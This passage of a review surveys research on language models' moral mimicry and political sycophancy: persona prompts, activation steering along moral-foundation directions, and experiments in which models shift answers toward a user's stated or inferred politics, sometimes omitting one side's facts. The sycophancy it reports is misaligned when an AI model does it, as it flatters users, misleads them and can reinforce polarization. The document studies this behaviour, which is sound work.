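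The policy survey had ten questions on matters such as health insurance, defence spending and abortion. On these, all six models did exaggerate the Republican position more than the human respondents, whose γ was 0.44. Part of the excess may come from the data. The survey series runs from 1948 to 2020, so a model that describes today's parties will look extreme next to answers from less polarized decades.

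In one condition, Jeoung and colleagues showed a model its first answer, explained how people overrate a group's most distinctive traits, and asked it to revise the answer. On the moral questionnaire, this warning lowered their measure of stereotyping in five of the six models. GPT-4's score fell from 157 to 18, compared with 23 for the real answers.

These results concern what a model predicts about a party, and a model might exaggerate more or less when it writes as a party member. But the persona studies of DaVinci2 and the open-weight models found similar inaccuracy, as the conservative label often made the match with real conservatives worse in both. The evidence that models shift in the expected direction is therefore stronger than the evidence that they match real partisans accurately.

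### Moral foundations inside the models

All of this evidence comes from what models write. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) instead examines models' activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. The study covers seven models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, each in a base version, trained only to predict text, and a post-trained version.

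They began with about 200 short scenarios for each foundation and another 200 or so for breaches of ordinary social norms, such as bad manners. For each foundation, they averaged the model's activations at the end of the scenarios and subtracted the average for a contrasting set. The result is a direction in activation space along which the model's state moves when a text involves that foundation, such as authority.

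A subtraction of this kind always yields some direction, so they tested the directions on new material, Reddit posts that people had labelled with moral foundations. In all seven base models, all five directions separated posts with the matching label from other posts, though sometimes only faintly. The AUC was above 0.55 in all 35 cases, where guessing gives 0.5. Authority had the clearest direction and loyalty the weakest. The directions must come from learning to predict text, since the base models already had them. Post-training strengthened some and weakened others, depending on the model family.

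Yu and colleagues then tested whether the directions affect what a model does, using a technique called steering. While the model runs, they add a multiple of the direction v to its activation h:

h′ = h + αv

A positive α should raise the model's concern with that foundation, and a negative α should lower it. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation, scores on a newer version of the moral foundations questionnaire rose and fell roughly in proportion to α. Steering also shifted answers to a question about political ideology, and the binding foundations were linked to conservatism, as they are in people. *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates* (2026) examines the same link by conditioning models on particular moral values and looking at the political positions that result.

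Yu and colleagues present their findings as an alternative to "moral mimicry", by which they mean a superficial match with patterns in the training data. Simmons uses the term without making any claim about what happens inside a model, so the two findings are compatible. A model that represents authority and care as distinct concepts is better able to write in both a conservative and a liberal voice.

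Having these directions also doesn't give a model a stable moral view. A model needs a concept of authority to argue for or against obedience, and steering can push the same model's answers up or down. Yu and colleagues found the directions in Llama and Qwen models. Models from these families also gave different moral answers under different personas in the studies by Münker and by Liu and colleagues.

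The steering experiments also change a moral foundation and observe the political answer, whereas Simmons changed the political label and observed the moral vocabulary. To connect the two, researchers could measure how far "As a liberal" and "As a conservative" move a model along each foundation's direction, then block that movement and see whether the difference between the liberal and conservative arguments disappears. If the difference remained, the label would be acting through something else, such as learned phrases that partisans tend to use.

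## Tests that give the political identity to the user

Simmons's persona prompts, such as "As a conservative, here are the moral arguments for why", look much like the prompts researchers use to test for sycophancy. Törnberg and Schimmel opened their questions with "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question" in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026). The conservative in their prompt is the person asking, rather than the speaker of the text as in Simmons's, and the model is supposed to give its own answer.

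The difference can be unclear for a model trained as an assistant, because its training presents prompts as messages from a user. GPT-3.5 might have processed Simmons's opening words as a description of the person typing. But OPT also showed the effect, and this explanation does not work for OPT because its training did not distinguish users from other writers.

### Whether moral mimicry is sycophancy

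Simmons distinguishes moral mimicry from sycophancy by what the experimenter changes and measures. In concurrent work on sycophancy from 2022, Perez and colleagues found that models in a dialogue tend to repeat the user's political views, and that this tendency grows with model size above roughly 10 billion parameters. They changed the user's views and measured the political views in the answer, whereas Simmons changed the speaker's label and measured moral vocabulary.

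Some later papers blur this distinction. Yu and colleagues describe moral mimicry as adapting justifications to "a prompter's perceived identity". Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, tie it to "user demographics" but later correctly describe Simmons's prompts as personas.

One experiment suggests that the distinction matters little. In *GermanPartiesQA*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2024) asked models to agree, disagree or stay neutral on 418 policy statements from the Wahl-o-Mat, a German website that compares voters' answers with those of the parties. They began the prompt with either "I am" or "You are" and gave the name, party and background of a leading politician. They expected "You are" to have the stronger effect. The table shows how closely ChatGPT-3.5's answers matched those of the politician's party, where 100 is full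 agreement.

| Politician's party | No identity | "I am" | "You are" |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPD (centre-left) | 61.6 | 66.3 | 66.7 |
| CDU/CSU (conservative) | 54.7 | 63.4 | 67.8 |
| Greens | 63.5 | 73.0 | 70.0 |
| FDP (economically liberal) | 53.3 | 62.0 | 61.0 |
| AfD (right-wing) | 43.3 | 54.6 | 55.9 |
| Left | 58.8 | 69.2 | 65.4 |

Batzner and colleagues saw no notable difference between the two prompts and proposed calling both effects "personalization", partly because a test like this cannot measure flattery or intent. The gaps for the CDU/CSU, the Greens and the Left are larger than the variation of about one point between repeated runs, but they are not all in the same direction. The published comparison covers only one model, which is now old. It also names real politicians, so the model could draw on what it had learned about those individuals.

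In *German Voter Personas Can Radicalize LLM Chatbots via the Echo Chamber Effect*, Bleick, Feldhus and colleagues also gave chatbots biographies of German politicians and voters. They found that the chatbots gave sycophantic answers and that AfD biographies were among the most influential.

### Conservative and progressive askers

Törnberg and Schimmel collected 30,990 answers from six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their main comparison used the 500 Pew Research Center survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans differ most. For each question, they checked whether the model's answer was closer to the Democrats' answers or the Republicans'.

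With no information about the asker, the models were closer to Democrats on 70–77% of the questions. When the asker was a conservative Republican, the share fell to 14–43%, a drop of 28 to 62 percentage points depending on the model. When the asker was a progressive Democrat, it rose by only 10 to 17 points, to 85–93%. When the asker claimed to be a university researcher auditing AI, the share changed by no more than five points, so an introduction alone does not explain the large drop.

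Törnberg and Schimmel attribute the imbalance to how the models answer when they know nothing about the asker. On the 30 most partisan questions, they asked the models which answer the asker wanted to hear. With no information about the asker, the models named the Democratic answer 75% of the time, compared with 87% for a progressive asker and 19% for a conservative one. If a model already answers as though a Democrat were asking, its answers have little room to change when it is told that the asker is a Democrat.

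They also report that the models that started furthest left moved furthest right for conservative users, with a correlation of 0.80. This is weaker support, because with only six models the correlation falls just short of statistical significance. The shift is also measured from the starting position, which alone tends to produce a correlation between the two.

Another objection is that a model could take "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" as a request for a conservative answer, in which case the cue would work like a persona prompt. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this probably explains part of the shift. It is unlikely to explain all of it, because they found the same imbalance, though weaker, when the asker only claimed to work for the conservative Heritage Foundation or the progressive Center for American Progress.

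### Identity and opinion as separate signals

A user who mentions being conservative may also state an opinion, and a model could respond to either. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (Fu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of each separately on 13 models. The models were given 450 short news items written for the study, each with evidence for both the left and the right, and asked to comment in up to 200 words. Some prompts added a profile of the user, based on one of nine political groups that Pew had identified in the American public. Others added a first-person opinion that revealed nothing about who held it. Three language models then rated each comment from −10 (extreme left) to +10 (extreme right).

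All 13 models moved towards the politics of the profile, even when the user had expressed no opinion. The two most responsive models, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-4.7, moved by as much as 9.0 points to the right and 7.0 to the left. Fu and colleagues measured each model's susceptibility as the gap between its shift for right-leaning signals and its shift for left-leaning ones:

| Model | Susceptibility to identity | Susceptibility to opinion |
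|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 15.8 | −5.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.6 | 10.3 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 4.0 | 8.3 |

The negative figure means that Kimi moved away from the user's stated opinion, so it would appear resistant in a sycophancy test that uses only stated opinions. Across all 13 models, the two susceptibilities had a rank correlation of −0.76, meaning that the models that followed identity most tended to follow opinion least. The exact scores deserve some caution because when people rated 100 of the comments written for users with both a profile and an opinion, their ratings correlated only moderately with those of the model judges (0.63).

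Identity and opinion together moved the models much less than the sum of their separate effects. Sometimes identity outweighed opinion. When a user from the Committed Conservatives group argued for a left-wing position, Kimi still moved 6.9 points to the right.

Fu and colleagues also gave five of the models their own political personas. The persona changed a model's starting position but hardly affected how far the user could move it, explaining at most 1.3% of the variation in the size of the shift. This is evidence that personas and user cues aren't interchangeable. If they were, a persona should weaken the effect of a user cue, just as identity and opinion weakened each other's. The similar scores for "I am" and "You are" in GermanPartiesQA could then come from two processes that happen to produce shifts of similar size.

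### Why leftward shifts differ between the studies

Progressive users barely moved the models in Törnberg and Schimmel's experiment, but left-leaning users moved some models a long way in Fu and colleagues' experiment. Much of the difference probably comes from the different baselines. Törnberg and Schimmel started from survey answers that already leaned left, and a share that starts at 77% can rise by at most 23 points. Fu and colleagues started from comments on news items with evidence for both sides, which should leave the models more room to move in either direction.

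The experiments also differed in design. Törnberg and Schimmel used one sentence about the asker and multiple-choice answers, while Fu and colleagues used a detailed profile and free text. The shift of 7.0 is the most extreme among the models Fu and colleagues tested, whereas Törnberg and Schimmel's figures cover every model they tested. Neither result shows that models are inherently more willing to please one side.

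### Other countries and less direct signals

In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) modelled their term "ideological mimicry" on Simmons's "moral mimicry". They define it as a shift in a model's political stance towards the position that the interaction signals. Unlike Simmons's definition, theirs allows the signal to come from the user and makes political stance the outcome.

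They tested models on contentious topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. In one experiment, eight models answered survey questions after reading a biography of the user that combined political ideology with race, gender, age and education. On a five-point scale, the gap between a model's answers to liberals and to conservatives ranged from 0.61 for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 1.48 for Qwen 3.6 27B. Ideology was the strongest predictor of every model's answers, and the other traits had very little effect. A model may therefore change its answers for a user who states a political identity but change them very little for one who mentions only their age or education.

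Users can also reveal their politics through their choice of words. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues asked models the same policy questions using each side's preferred terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Changing the terms reversed which side the model supported in 16.9% of the paired questions for seven open-weight models and 4.2% for three closed ones. This is weaker evidence that models respond to the user's politics, because a loaded term can also change what the question implies.

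The effect also appears in Brazil. La Banca (2026) reports in *Artificial intelligence acts as an ‘ideological chameleon’ and may deepen political polarization* that Soares and colleagues tested 21 models with a left-wing user, a right-wing user and no information about the user. All 21 moved towards the user's side. Llama 3.1 8B moved least, and Gemma 3 27B and GPT-5 Nano moved most. Answers differed more on public safety and the economy than on corruption, justice and democratic institutions. The researchers suspect that developers' safeguards against political misinformation kept answers on the last three topics more stable.

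### Real conversation histories

Few people start a conversation with a chatbot by stating their political identity. To get closer to ordinary use, Jain and colleagues had 38 American students use a chatbot for whatever they liked over two weeks. The students sent an average of 90 queries each. GPT-4.1 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 then explained a possible government policy on each of ten political topics, with and without the student's conversation history. The students rated how closely each explanation matched their own views, from 1 to 4.

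Adding the history made no significant difference on average, but it mattered when the model could infer the student's politics. Jain and colleagues had each model guess the student's views, and the student rated the guess from −2 (very inaccurate) to +2 (very accurate). If the model made no guess, the score was 0. Each extra point of accuracy was associated with a closer match between the model's explanations and the student's views, by 0.20 points for Claude and 0.12 for GPT-4.1 Mini. Compared with no guess, a very accurate guess was therefore associated with a rise of 0.40 points for Claude and 0.24 for GPT-4.1 Mini.

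These effects look small next to those of explicit labels, though the scales differ. The students whose views the models guessed well may also differ from the others in other ways, such as by having talked about politics more, so the study cannot show that the guess itself caused the closer match. Still, it suggests that experiments with explicit labels overstate the effect on users whose conversations reveal little about politics.

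### Political stance and moral language

All of these experiments measure political stance, and none counts moral words or scores moral foundations. Fu and colleagues came closest by checking for moral judgments that went beyond the evidence in the news item, but they did not record which moral values the model appealed to.

Stance and moral language can change independently. A model could support gun control when the user is liberal and oppose it when the user is conservative, while appealing to care both times, first for the victims of shootings and then for families who want to defend themselves. It could also support gun control with both users but argue from harm with one and from public order with the other. The user experiments would detect only the change in stance, and Simmons's method would detect only the change in moral language.

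No published study seems to have measured how a model's use of moral foundations changes with its user's politics, though it is plausible that models fit their moral arguments to the person they are talking to. A small change to Simmons's design would test this directly. The scenario and verdict would stay the same, but the speaker would have no political label, and the user would say "I am a conservative" or "I am a liberal" before asking for the arguments.

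### Where the two effects come from

Researchers often attribute sycophancy to training on human preferences. People compare answers, and the developer trains the model to produce more answers like the ones people preferred. If people prefer answers that agree with them, the model learns to agree. Models may also learn sycophancy by imitation, because the human text they are trained to predict contains many examples of people adjusting what they say to suit their listeners.

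OPT showed the persona effect after being trained only to predict text, so the effect does not require preference training. The cause of the user effect remains unclear, because Simmons never gave OPT a user with political views. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues cite evidence from Perez and colleagues that preference training can increase agreement with users. They also cite Wei and colleagues, who found that increasing a model's size and training it to follow requests (instruction tuning) increased agreement on political questions. Both findings would fit a tendency that begins with imitation and grows stronger in later training.

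In Fu and colleagues' tests, Kimi followed the user's identity but resisted the user's opinion. This is hard to explain by a single learned tendency to please users, which should make a model follow both. To respond to an identity alone, a model has to supply the views that usually go with it, as it must for Simmons's persona prompts. The user effect may therefore depend partly on the same associations as moral mimicry, although the two behaviours differ.

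Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, give another reason to take imitation seriously. They gave nine models profiles of users' personalities and backgrounds that left out their politics. With a profile, the models challenged the user's view of a problem more often when giving personal advice, but became more open to the user's position in a debate. Kelley and Riedl suggest that the models reproduce how advisers and peers behave in the training text. But preference training could also teach models to behave differently in different situations, so the result does not establish imitation as the cause. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues, whose own experiment could not identify the cause, recommend comparing versions of the same model from successive stages of training.

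### Bridging divides or reinforcing them

Whether morally tailored arguments work matters more to a reader than why a model produces them. Simmons cites 2015 research by Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer, which found that political arguments are more persuasive when they appeal to the audience's own moral values, a technique psychologists call moral reframing. Simmons also cites a 2022 study by Rabia Kodapanakkal and colleagues, which found that moral and nonmoral arguments both persuade, but that moral arguments make people see the issue in more moral terms and nonmoral arguments do the reverse. Moral reframing could therefore persuade someone on one issue and still make compromise harder.

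*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) cites studies from 2024 and 2025 in which conversations with AI changed people's beliefs and AI-written arguments moved their political attitudes. These results do not show that matching an argument to the reader's moral values makes it more persuasive. To test that, researchers would need to have a model write matched and unmatched arguments for the same position and compare their effects on readers. Models may also match arguments poorly. Several persona studies found that models misjudge what conservatives value, and an argument based on a caricature could put real conservatives off.

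Moral reframing can help people understand each other if the model uses the reader's values to argue for a position the reader rejects. But the user experiments found that models tend to move the conclusion towards the reader's views. If the moral language also shifted, conservatives and liberals would each get conclusions they already agree with, argued in their own moral terms, which would reinforce their existing beliefs. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues warn of this risk but did not test effects on users.

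The shift may also be hard to notice. Fu and colleagues' judges flagged 9% of comments for leaving out one side's facts or arguments when the prompt gave no user information, 20% when it gave only the user's identity, and 28% when the user stated an opinion. A user who has stated no opinion also has less reason to suspect that the answer is tailored.

Zanoni Dias, one of the Brazilian researchers, told La Banca that users can ask for arguments on both sides. Users may also be able to make more specific requests, since the models in Simmons's experiment usually produced relevant arguments for whichever verdict the prompt dictated. A conservative could ask for the best case for a liberal policy in terms of loyalty, authority or sanctity, and a liberal could ask for the best case for a conservative policy in terms of care or fairness.
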